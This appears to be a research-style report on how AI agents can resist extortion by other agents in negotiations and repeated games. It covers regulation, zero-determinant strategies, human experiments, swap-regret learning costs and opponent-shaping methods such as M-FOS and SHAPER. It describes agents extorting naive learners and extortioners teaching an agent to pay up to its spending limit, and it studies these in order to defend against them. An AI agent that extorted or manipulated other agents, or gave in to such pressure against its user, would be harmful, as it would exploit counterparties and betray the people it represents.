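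Some of these rules could conflict with a swap-regret standard. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise the state laws and the Senate bill for trying to stop algorithms from passing information to each other, even through their ordinary market behaviour. They prove that learners with vanishing swap regret cannot in general avoid producing useful information of this kind, so a complete ban would rule out the learners that their audit is meant to encourage. They suggest legally protecting algorithms that pass statistical tests on real data and scrutinising vendors that serve several competitors more closely.

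Technical standards can establish what an agent is allowed to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed mandates to prove that a user authorised a purchase. A mandate can limit the agent's spending, but an extortioner could still teach the agent to pay up to the limit.

Anthropic is working on its own negotiation rules. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, the company is studying how often an agent should consult its user and how wary it should be of other agents. It has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. The company declined to comment. In April it had written that the policy and legal frameworks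 for agents that make deals on people's behalf did not yet exist.

An experiment in September showed why such rules might matter. Anthropic employees had agents trade books for them, and agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, 凤凰网 reports. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their users' lists so that everyone would get one. A rule that protected these agents from exploitation would have to allow that kind of generosity.

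The White House accord of September 2026 introduces audits, but its commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

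An auditor could read "model safety" broadly enough to include how an agent treats other companies' agents, but no reported commitment requires this. The control standards that the companies plan to set in January could still include such a requirement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules.

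## Does resisting extortion cost an agent its cooperation?

If an agent responds to incentives, its partners can reward it for cooperating, but extortioners can also punish it for refusing their demands. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learner that chooses single moves escapes extortion but also loses cooperation. A learner that chooses whole strategies can cooperate, but extortioners can exploit it. Some fixed strategies do better than either kind of learner. They cooperate with their own kind and make extortion unprofitable, though they give up a modest amount of their own payoff to do so.

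### Learning moves or learning strategies

Suppose a no-regret learner chooses between cooperating and defecting in each round, with Press and Dyson's payoffs. Whenever it cooperates, it would have earned more that round by defecting: 2 points more if the other player cooperated, and 1 more if the other defected. Each cooperative move therefore adds at least 1 point to its regret. If its regret averages r per round, it cooperates in at most a share r of the rounds. (The theorem by Deng and colleagues on learners with two actions excludes games in which one action is always worse, so the prisoner's dilemma needs this separate argument.)

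An extortioner earns at most 1 point when the learner defects and at most 5 when it cooperates, so its average is at most

1 + 4r

If the regret r is 0.01, the extortioner gets at most 1.04 points a round. If it enforces a factor of 3, the learner gets at most 1.013. Both scores approach 1 as the regret shrinks.

The learner does no better with a fair partner. A tit-for-tat player copies the learner's defections, so both get about 1 point a round when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Defecting therefore loses the learner 2 points a round with a fair partner, compared with 0.91 with the extortioner.

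Now let the learner choose a strategy for a whole long game and learn from its average score:

| Learner's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against the factor-3 extortioner | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner can again cooperate with fair partners, but it can also be extorted again. A learner that met only the extortioner and resisted by playing tit-for-tat would have a regret of 0.91 per round. So no algorithm can keep refusing a committed extortioner and also have vanishing regret over these three strategies.

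A mix of extortioners and constant defectors can protect a learner from extortion if it cannot tell them apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. Always cooperating earns 0.91 points more than tit-for-tat against each extortioner and 1 point less against each defector, so the learner prefers tit-for-tat unless extortioners outnumber defectors by more than 11 to 10. A learner that can tell its opponents apart loses this protection, because it can retaliate against the defectors and still give in to the extortioners. The variety of opponents also mattered in Weis and colleagues' experiments, where agents that trained without fixed opponents ended up defecting.

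### Extortion in evolving populations

As a strategy spreads through a population, it meets copies of itself more often. This hurts extortioners, which earn only 1 point a round from each other. Adami and Hintze conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that a population of extortioners cannot keep out other strategies, because a newcomer that cooperates with them earns more than they earn from each other.

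They also simulated a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points against win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The zero-determinant strategy won each match by about 2.45 points to 2. But win-stay, lose-shift earns 3 points against its own copies, and it drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction even when win-stay, lose-shift started with only a tenth of the population.

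Extortioners last longer among players that never refuse extortion. With the usual payoffs, when four in nine players are factor-3 extortioners and the rest are unconditional cooperators, both types average about 2.5 points. But a player that always defected would average 3.2 points in that population, so its arrival would upset the balance.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion can help cooperation get started. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up some of its own payoff to raise the other's by more. Among players who always defect, an extortioner does as well as everyone else, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift replaces the extortioners if the population is large enough. When mutation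 could produce any strategy that remembers one round, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring another player matters more than scoring well.

The result changes if extortioners and targets belong to separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. In simulations of hosts and the microbes living inside them, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts became extortioners and, in one simulation, took more than 90 percent of the gains from cooperation. The slower side is in effect committed to its strategy and the faster side adapts to it, so learning quickly can be a disadvantage for a target.

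Generous strategies do better than extortionate ones within a single population. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, credit Stewart and Plotkin with identifying zero-determinant strategies that forgive defectors and still dominate evolving populations. An extortioner claims the larger share of any gain above 1 point. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall below 3. If s_G is its score, s_O the other player's and χ its factor, it enforces

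3 − s_G = χ(3 − s_O)

Two generous players each earn 3, and neither ever outscores its partner. Winning matches mattered little to the final ranking in the tournament by Knight and colleagues. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won 85 percent of its matches but finished near the bottom, while one generous strategy finished 31st without winning any.

### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse extortion even when it costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know their opponent was a program, and they earned 10 cents a point. Sixteen played against a factor-3 extortioner, 16 against a generous program with the same factor, and the rest against milder versions of the two.

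Always cooperating would have earned the students the most, but they cooperated in only 34 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 68 percent with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing generous programs. The factor-3 extortioner still outscored its opponents, but it earned only 1.92 points a round, while the generous program earned 2.37.

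For every 10 percentage points by which students cut their cooperation with the factor-3 extortion program, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. The researchers describe this as costly punishment, with a ratio of losses close to that in other punishment experiments. But the programs could not learn, so the students' refusals never led to a better offer.

Longer games helped the extortioner only when people knew they were playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment with 256 students and the same two factor-3 programs. The experiment varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer. Extortion beat generosity only in the long games with informed students, by 2.94 points a round to 2.26. In those games, cooperation with the extortioner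 rose from 56 percent in the first hundred rounds to 76 percent in the last hundred. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing their opponent was a computer kept resisting.

The researchers suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Resisting extortion also makes less sense against a program that will never change, so an extortioner could gain by pretending to be one.

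Unequal power can make people extort their partners. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, put one student in each group in charge of two games, each with a different partner. In some groups, this student could also replace one partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting and earning nothing. The researchers counted students as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it worthwhile for their partners to cooperate. Of the 29 students who could replace a partner, 13 became extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who could not. The 13 extortioners earned 2.71 points per interaction and their partners 1.61. When the student in charge did not extort, both sides earned 2.21.

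The partners had little choice, because most who resisted were soon replaced. A company that can easily switch between competing agents has similar power over them. A strategy that resists extortion in a two-player game may fail when the extortioner can find another target.

Rewards for winning have a similar effect. Becks and Milinski had pairs of students play 49 rounds, some with a €10 bonus for finishing at least 10 percent ahead. Without the bonus, some players used something close to a generous strategy, and there was no sign of extortion. With it, cooperation fell from 55 to 35 percent of moves, and some players became extortioners who kept extorting when their partners retaliated. The extortioners earned less from the game itself than the generous players did, and came out ahead only because of the bonus. Training an agent to beat its opponents instead of to score well would give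 it the same incentive.

Information about past behaviour can help extortioners too. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a game in which only one of the two roles can gain from extortion. A player in that role extorts by cooperating just often enough that the other still does best by cooperating. Partners changed every round. When they could see how often a player had cooperated, 10 of 29 players earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them, and 17 of 29 did so when they chose a strategy in advance. When partners could see only the last move, none of the 27 players in either version managed it. A visible record let players build a reputation for cooperating often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for their partners, though this could be well short of fair.

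### Strategies that make fairness pay

The students' refusals would have worked better on an extortioner that could learn. The unbending strategies that Chen and Fu describe lead such an extortioner to play fair, because they meet two conditions against every extortionate zero-determinant strategy:

- The extortioner's score does not depend on the multiplier φ, which sets how quickly the extortioner responds, so it cannot gain by adjusting φ.
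- The extortioner's score falls whenever it raises its extortion factor.

Generous zero-determinant strategies resist extortion and still cooperate. Suppose a generous player with a factor of 3 faces the extortioner, whose factor is also 3. The generous player enforces 3 − s_G = 3(3 − s_E) and the extortioner enforces s_E − 1 = 3(s_G − 1), where s_G and s_E are their scores. Both equations hold only if the extortioner earns 2.5 points and the generous player 1.5. The extortioner would earn 2.6 points with a factor of 2, 2.38 with a factor of 10, and 3 by playing fair, so it does better by demanding less. Against a target that always cooperates, it would do better by demanding more.

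PSO Gambler, the unbending strategy found by an automated search, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after defecting against a cooperator. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after cooperating against a defector, and with probability 0.12 after mutual defection. It finished fourth in the tournament by Knight and colleagues, so its resistance did not stop it from cooperating profitably with many other strategies.

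The average scores of these strategies in a long game can be worked out from their probabilities:

| Fixed strategy | With its own copy | Against the factor-3 extortioner | Extortioner's score | Against a constant defector | Rounds to recover from one mistaken defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 0 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Never |
| PSO Gambler | 3 | 1.30 | 1.91 | 0.80 | About 100 |
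| Generous, factor 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 5 or 6 |

No opponent, however it learns, can average more than 3 points against any of the last three strategies, because always cooperating is the best reply to each. This includes shapers such as M-FOS, since a fixed strategy has no learning for them to steer. In this game, an agent can therefore resist extortion and still cooperate fully with others that use the same strategy.

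Resisting extortion does lose an agent points against opponents that never change. The generous strategy earns 0.41 points a round less than complying would against a fixed factor-3 extortioner, and 0.31 less than defecting in return would against a constant defector. Mistakes are a bigger problem for PSO Gambler and tit-for-tat, whose copies recover from them slowly or not at all.

A strategy can do well among cooperators without being unbending, and win-stay, lose-shift is an example. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner facing it earns 2.36 points with an extortion factor of 3 and 2.56 with a factor of 10. The extortioner could earn 3 by cooperating fairly from the start, but if it adjusts its factor in small steps, it will raise the factor instead.

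Unbending strategies can also fail to get an opponent that learns gradually to cooperate. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* analyses learners in the donation game that respond only to the other player's last move. Generous strategies lead all of these learners to full cooperation, but some strategies of PSO Gambler's type do so only if the learner is already cooperative enough. In one example, the benefit is 4, the cost is 1, and the learner never cooperates after the other player defects. If it also cooperates less than one time in seven after the other player cooperates, a small increase in cooperation lowers its score, so it drifts towards constant defection even though it would score higher with full cooperation.

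The extortioner also has to recognise that it would score higher by playing fairly. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) reports that Axelrod, who ran early computer tournaments of the game, listed clarity as a trait of successful strategies. An agent that refuses to give in to extortion benefits from being easy to read, because its opponent's best reply is to cooperate, although being easy to read is usually a weakness against an exploiter.

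### Learning rules that value fairness

An unbending strategy avoids extortion by not learning. That is practical in a game with two moves and known payoffs, but most agents have to learn which behaviour is cooperative. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* examines whether a different learning rule can give similar protection.

Under both rules in the study, the learner tries small random changes to its current strategy. A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own score. A learner using the alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, mostly keeps changes that raise the two players' total score when their scores are close, and changes that narrow the gap when their scores are far apart.

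The researchers ran 100,000 pairs of learners from random starting strategies in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6 percent of runs. When one of the two used the fairness rule, most pairs ended up cooperating. If both learners start by defecting, their scores are equal, so the fair learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. If its partner takes advantage, their scores become unequal, and the fair learner makes its cooperation conditional. Eventually the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

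The learner needs to aim for both a high total score and equal scores. A learner that aimed only for a high total cooperated unconditionally, and its selfish partner defected. One that aimed only for equality got equal but low scores.

The researchers then let the learning rules themselves compete, with the more successful rule spreading. When they compared scores after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After about 60 steps, the fairness rule took over even when it started rare. So selfish learning is unstable only if learners keep their rule long enough to benefit from the fairness rule. Exceptions occurred in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest total score but split it unfairly, because the fairness rule cannot raise the average score in those games.

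The fairness rule also fits how people behaved in the 2014 experiment. Students' cooperation with the factor-3 generous program rose from about 31 percent in the first three rounds to 85 percent in the last three, while cooperation with the extortioner ended at 33 percent. In simulations against the same programs, selfish learners learned to cooperate with both, but fair learners did not fully cooperate with the extortioner.

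This is a promising answer for agents that have to learn, but an agent using the fairness rule needs to know the other player's payoffs. An extortioner that could hide its gains might pass as a fair partner, and equal scores may not be fair in a game where the players' positions differ. The study tested the rule against ordinary learners and fixed programs, none of which had been trained to exploit it, so a shaper may find weaknesses in it.

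### A test that would settle the question

The open question is whether a learning agent can do what the generous strategy does in a game where nobody has labelled the moves. Recent agents have each done part of this. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocators held M-FOS to a nearly even score, but only in the two-move game. Savcı's league-trained agents (2026) faced newly trained exploiters, but these were free-riders, and the agents could increase their own immediate reward by resisting them. Lee and colleagues' DUOS (2026) mostly cooperated with copies of itself, but it also extorted naive learners.

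A convincing test would put one agent through all of the following without changing its training in between:

1. The agent plays with its own copies and with cooperative agents from other developers. It should earn nearly as much as full cooperation would give it, even when moves sometimes go wrong.
2. New extortioners train against the agent while it is still learning. They should earn no more than they would by cooperating fairly.
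3. The agent meets extortioners of kinds it never trained against, including some that look further ahead, some that change strategy between games and some that can replace it with another partner.
4. It meets extortioners that never give in, which would measure what its refusals cost.

The second and third steps matter most, because an agent can easily pass against adversaries it has practised on. The test should also include some negotiations in ordinary language, where an agent has to work out for itself which offers are fair. If agents that passed the first step kept failing the next two, and agents that resisted extortion kept failing the first, that would be good evidence that learning agents lose cooperation by resisting extortion. A single agent that passed the first three steps would show that an agent can do both, and the fourth step would show how much its owner pays for it.

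## What each defence costs in computation

Some defences need almost no computation. An agent that plays the generous strategy, for example, only looks up one of four probabilities and draws a random number. But a learner with low swap regret needs much more experience than an ordinary one, and a developer who trains an agent against extortioners has to train the extortioners too. The table compares what each defence adds to a naive learner. The entries for surrogate goals, leagues and partner pools are estimates based on how the methods work.

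| Defence | Extra work per decision or update | Extra experience | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous fixed strategy | None | None | None |
| Reward for paying back | Estimates of each agent's effect on the other | Little | None |
| Surrogate goal, three-step version | Up to two more model calls | None | None |
| Low swap regret over 100 actions | About 100 times as much | About 100 times as many rounds | None |
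| LOLA | Second derivatives | More play, to estimate them | None |
| League against extortioners | None after training | Many complete learning histories | One new extortioner per generation |
| Varied pool of partners | None after training | About twice as many games | None |

### One learner for every action

The method described earlier for keeping swap regret low, which Blum and Mansour introduced in *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action and combines their recommendations. If copy i recommends action j with probability qᵢⱼ, the learner needs probabilities p that satisfy

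pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ qᵢⱼ for every action j

Suppose the copies make these recommendations:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy for Left | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Copy for Mid | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Copy for Right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner then plays Left, Mid and Right with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For Mid, the equation gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/2. Mathematicians call p the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one state to another.

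This condition makes the learner's swap regret equal to the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets. Since copy i receives payoffs scaled by pᵢ, the copies' own recommendations together earn exactly what the learner earns. Their best fixed actions would together have earned what the learner could have earned by replacing each action with its best alternative.

It also explains the cost. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a good ordinary algorithm has a total regret of about √(T ln N) after T rounds. If N copies share the rounds equally, each has a regret of about √((T/N) ln N), and together they have √(N T ln N). To bring the average per round down to ε, the learner needs these numbers of rounds, which Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, also give:

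- ordinary regret: ln N / ε²
- swap regret: N ln N / ε²

With 100 actions and a target of 0.1, the agent needs about 460 rounds for ordinary regret and 46,000 for swap regret, ignoring constant factors. At one demand a day, that is 15 months for ordinary regret and 126 years for swap regret. With only two actions, such as paying and refusing, ordinary regret is enough and takes about 70 rounds.

The arithmetic is a much smaller problem. A hundred copies with a hundred weights each have 10,000 numbers to update per round, compared with 100 for an ordinary learner. Over 46,000 rounds that makes 460 million updates, which a laptop could do in seconds. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a total running time of about N³ for a fixed target, because the learner has to solve a system of equations for p in every round.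 This becomes slow with many thousands of actions, but most agents would run out of rounds to learn from first.

These figures assume that the learner finds out what every action would have earned. The target of a disguised smear campaign, for example, may see only the result of the action it took. In that case, the best earlier guarantee that Dagan and colleagues cite requires N² ln N / ε² rounds, or about 4.6 million in the same example.

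*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when all agents learn in the same way, Blum and Mansour's method can have a total swap regret that grows only as a power of ln T, rather than as √T. But an extortioner has no reason to learn in the same way as its target.

### Learning at several speeds

In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan and colleagues found a method that depends far less on the number of actions. It relies on the fact that swap regret can exceed ordinary regret only if the learner changes its probabilities over time. If the probabilities stay fixed, replacing actions only turns one fixed mix of actions into another, and no fixed mix earns more than the best single action.

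A learner that never changed would be useless, so the method combines copies that change at different speeds:

1. Let M be the number of updates an ordinary algorithm needs to bring its average regret down to ε₀.
2. Run d copies of it. The first updates every round, the second every M rounds, the third every M² rounds, and so on.
3. Restart each copy after it has made M updates.
4. In each round, pick one of the copies at random and play what it recommends.

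After Mᵈ rounds, the average swap regret is at most ε₀ + 1/d. To see why, let Aₖ be the average payoff from playing the best fixed action in each block of Mᵏ rounds. Copy k starts afresh in each of these blocks, so it earns at least Aₖ − ε₀. Its probabilities stay the same for Mᵏ⁻¹ rounds at a time, so no replacement rule could have earned it more than Aₖ₋₁. Averaged over all the copies, the possible gain from replacing actions is at most

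(1/d) Σₖ (Aₖ₋₁ − Aₖ + ε₀) = (A₀ − A_d)/d + ε₀ ≤ 1/d + ε₀

because the terms in between cancel and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The number of actions, N, affects the number of rounds only through its logarithm, which is part of M. But a lower target ε needs a larger d, and the number of rounds grows exponentially with d. Dagan and colleagues show that it is roughly (ln N / ε²) raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. Each round takes work proportional to N on average, since most copies rarely update.

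With 100 actions and a target of 0.1, the best choice is 12 copies, and the learner needs about 4 × 10⁵⁰ rounds. Blum and Mansour's 46,000 looks modest in comparison. The new method does better when there are very many actions and the target is loose. With a billion actions and a target of 0.5, half the range of payoffs, it needs about 400 million rounds, while Blum and Mansour's needs about 83 billion. (These are estimates from the formulas, again without constants.)

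### Why no algorithm can do much better

The two 2023 papers also prove that every algorithm faces a similar trade-off. According to Peng and Rubinstein, there are sequences of payoffs on which any learner's total swap regret is at least of the order of

min(T / ln T, √(N T))

apart from a small correction to the power of N. To reach an average of ε, a learner therefore needs about N/ε² rounds or about e^(1/ε) rounds, whichever is smaller. For 100 actions and a target of 0.1, those are 10,000 and 22,000. Blum and Mansour's method is within a factor of five of the smaller number, so a better algorithm could save only a little. At a target of 0.01, e^(1/ε) is about 10⁴³, so a learner with an enormous number of actions has no practical way to reach it.

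The sequence of payoffs does not have to respond to the learner, but an opponent that does respond can make the learner's problem harder. Peng and Rubinstein note that Blum and Mansour's rate is the best possible if the learner has to commit to a single action each round and the opponent reacts to it. An extortioner that watches whether the target pays is an opponent of this kind, so the shortcut for large numbers of actions may not help against it.

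### Games with several moves

In games with several moves, such as bargaining, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, compare the best known guarantees for a game with m possible positions. The last column works them out for 1,000 positions and a target of 0.1:

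| Replacements the learner compares itself with | Rounds needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed strategy (ordinary regret) | m/ε² | 100,000 |
| Linear changes to its strategy | m²/ε² | 100 million |
| Any replacement at all (swap regret) | m to a power of about 1/ε | About 10³⁰ |

They then prove that swap regret cannot come down to the level of the other two. Any learner needs at least

exp(c · min(m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

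rounds, for some constant c. The proof uses a game in which the learner makes just two choices, with one move by the environment in between.

The formula is not very informative about games of ordinary size. With 1,000 positions, m^(1/14) is only about 1.6. The exponent would reach 10c only if the game had 10¹⁴ positions and the target were one in a million. So the theorem rules out an algorithm that stays fast as games grow and targets shrink, but a usable one for a short negotiation could still exist.

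Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, stress that the limit holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because it lacks information about its opponent. They also examine whether players could skip the learning and directly compute the outcome, a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by systematically replacing the recommendations. In games where the players choose from a continuous range and their payoffs curve in a simple way, finding a reasonably short and accurate description of such an equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient solution. For ordinary multi-stage games the question is still open. In any case, a target of extortion would rarely know the other side's payoffs, which the calculation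 requires.

Keeping profile swap regret low is enough to prevent manipulation in these games. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that, with their algorithm, an opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value over T rounds is at most of the order of √(dT), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the game. For d = 1,000, the bound on the average gain per round falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 rounds, compared with 10³⁰ rounds for full swap regret. The algorithm has to store an average record of play with one entry for each pair of dimensions, which is about a million numbers for two players with 1,000-dimensional strategies. This is by far the most practical guarantee for games with several moves, but the agent has to see the strategy its opponent used.

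### Two cheaper cases

For some kinds of choice, a learner can reduce its swap regret in fewer rounds. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that picks a number between 0 and 1 each round, such as a price or a share to concede. The loss must not change too steeply, and it must be convex, which means that the loss from a choice halfway between two others is never more than the average of their losses. Over T rounds, the algorithm has a total swap regret of about √T ln T, while the best earlier bound grew roughly as T^(2/3). Cutting the average regret to a tenth now takes about a hundred times as many rounds instead of a thousand.

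The guarantee applies to extortion if the harm grows steadily with the shortfall in payment, because the target's loss is then convex. If the extortioner instead does the same harm for any shortfall, the loss drops suddenly at the amount demanded, so it is not convex and the guarantee does not apply.

Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, study choices made up of parts, such as a route through a network or a selection of up to m items from a list of d. There can be around dᵐ combinations, but the payoff is simply the sum of the payoffs of the parts. The learner sees only that sum. Their method needs little work per round in many such problems, and its average swap regret is of the order of

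ln(d ln T) / ln T

This falls so slowly that, for a list of 50 items, it reaches 0.1 only after about 10³⁶ rounds, ignoring constant factors. Kontogiannis and colleagues show that the slow rate is unavoidable when there are very many combinations. Their guarantee also assumes that the opponent fixes all the payoffs in advance, which an extortioner does not do.

### When the actions are sentences

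A language model's replies are also combinations, but the value of a sentence is not the sum of the values of its words. "I will pay" and "I will not pay" differ by one word, and the extortioner reacts differently to each. The combinatorial method therefore does not apply, and an agent has to treat each message as a separate action to get a guarantee over everything it might say.

Suppose the model writes messages of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages. These are estimates of the rounds needed for an average regret of 0.1, from the formulas above:

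| | 100 actions | 20-token messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | 460 | 21,600 |
| Swap regret, one copy per action | 46,000 | 2 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Swap regret, copies at several speeds | 4 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10⁷⁰ |
| Least that any method needs for swap regret | 10,000 | 22,000 |

Neither known method is usable for messages. But the gap between 22,000 and 10⁷⁰ is wide enough that a much better algorithm might exist at this target. To be usable, it would also have to avoid storing a separate weight for every message, and even the ordinary algorithm stores these weights in its simplest form.

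A more realistic option is to sort messages into a few types, such as paying, refusing, making a counter-offer and asking for time. With five types, Blum and Mansour's method needs about 800 rounds, but its guarantee covers only the choice between types. An opponent could still teach the agent to make ever more generous counter-offers, because they all count as the same action. A designer could divide counter-offers by amount, but the method would then have more actions and need more rounds.

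### What training adds

LOLA, which accounts for the other agent's next update, uses a second derivative for every pair of parameters made up of one from each agent. That means 25 derivatives for two five-parameter policies and 4 × 10¹⁸ for two models of 2 billion parameters each. Software can calculate the term LOLA needs without listing them all, using roughly as much computation as a few extra gradients, but estimates of second derivatives from samples of play are noisy. Zhou and colleagues add that current training methods make an opponent's next update hard to model, because they use a different step size for each weight and often reuse old experience.

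Shapers such as M-FOS avoid the derivatives by watching other agents learn, which takes a lot of play. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) trained their method, SHAPER, on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players move around an 8-by-8 grid and collect coins that determine how likely they are to cooperate. Training the shaper's network, which had only 21,896 parameters, took eight GPUs about five days, or 960 GPU-hours.

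Most of that effort went into repeating other agents' learning. Khan and colleagues list settings of 1,000 generations, 1,000 candidate shapers per generation and 500 episodes per trial. If each candidate faced its own learner, and the learner updated after every episode, the learners made an estimated 500 million updates. At 128 steps per episode, that is an estimated 64 billion steps of play, not counting games played in parallel.

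A league against extortion would have to train a new shaper in each generation. At 960 GPU-hours per shaper, ten generations would take 9,600 GPU-hours for this small game, not counting the training of the agent itself. This may be an overestimate, because each new shaper could start from the last one instead of from scratch. Leagues against free-riders need less computation, since an exploiter that trains against a frozen agent doesn't have to wait for its opponent to learn.

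A varied pool of partners adds less computation. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, each agent played half its games against fixed random strategies, which take almost no computation to run. If an agent still needs as many games against other learners as before, the pool doubles the number of games. Even so, their planner used 800,000 games of 100 rounds each, including those it learned from at the start, or 80 million rounds for a game with two possible moves. It also runs simulations before each move, which takes more computation for as long as the agent is in use.

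Training can take much less computation with Reciprocators, which receive a reward for returning favours and harm. Zhou and colleagues use an ordinary training run and add only a network that estimates the agents' influence on each other and a store of past play to train it on. In the Coin Game, the Reciprocator taught a naive learner to leave more of the other player's coins alone than M-FOS did, with a fraction of the experience. M-FOS also needs opponents that its developer can repeatedly reset to their starting point, which is impossible with a real counterpart. However, the Reciprocator has to see everything in the game, including the other player's rewards, which are usually private in a negotiation.

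### From small models to frontier models

None of these papers measures how much computation it would take to make a frontier model resist extortion. The nearest figures come from ShapeLLM, which Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on a single A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. They compressed a model of about 2 billion parameters to four bits per weight and trained only a small set of added weights. If each of the 200 to 300 training epochs was one trial, with five updates by the learner and one by the shaper, the pair played 100,000 to 150,000 rounds. That is far fewer than SHAPER's 64 billion steps, though ShapeLLM's game was much simpler and its agents began as trained language models.

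The computation for a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so repeating the same training with a model a hundred times larger would take about a hundred times as much computation. ShapeLLM's agents also answered with a single token. If both agents wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each move, they would produce about a thousand times as much text in every round of every trial. These are rough estimates for one shaper in one game, not for a league.

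The computation needed to train a model to withstand harmful prompts would be a poor guide to the computation needed to train it to withstand extortion. A prompt attack fits into one conversation, so a developer can quickly generate many attacks and train on each. A single extortion attempt that works through a model's weight updates takes a series of them. The comparison is better for a model whose weights stay fixed, because the extortion then also has to happen within one interaction.

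Letting a model reason for longer can help it recognise a threat or work out the best response to an opponent it understands. It cannot replace the rounds of experience that the swap-regret guarantees require, because that requirement holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power. The requirement assumes that the opponent might do anything, so a model that already knows how extortioners usually behave could need far less experience, but its protection would then depend on the extortioner behaving as expected.

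## Who can afford protection: effects on access to AI

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but extra model calls add to a user's bill every time the agent acts. Defences that need a lot of training therefore limit which companies can offer protected agents, while those that need a lot of computation when the agent runs limit which people can afford to use one.

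Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe both kinds of cost for AI agents in general. Only a few large companies can pay to train foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on. Using such a model costs far less, but complex tasks cost more, and more capable models usually have a higher price per token. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They infer this from how the industry works and do not measure it.

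### Costs paid once and costs paid in use

The defences divide roughly like this:

| Defence | What the developer pays once | What the user pays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Generous fixed strategy | Almost nothing | No extra computation |
| League or varied pool of partners | Training runs or extra games | No extra computation |
| Surrogate goal, fine-tuned | One fine-tuning run | No extra computation |
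| Surrogate goal, three-step version | Almost nothing | One or two more model calls per message |
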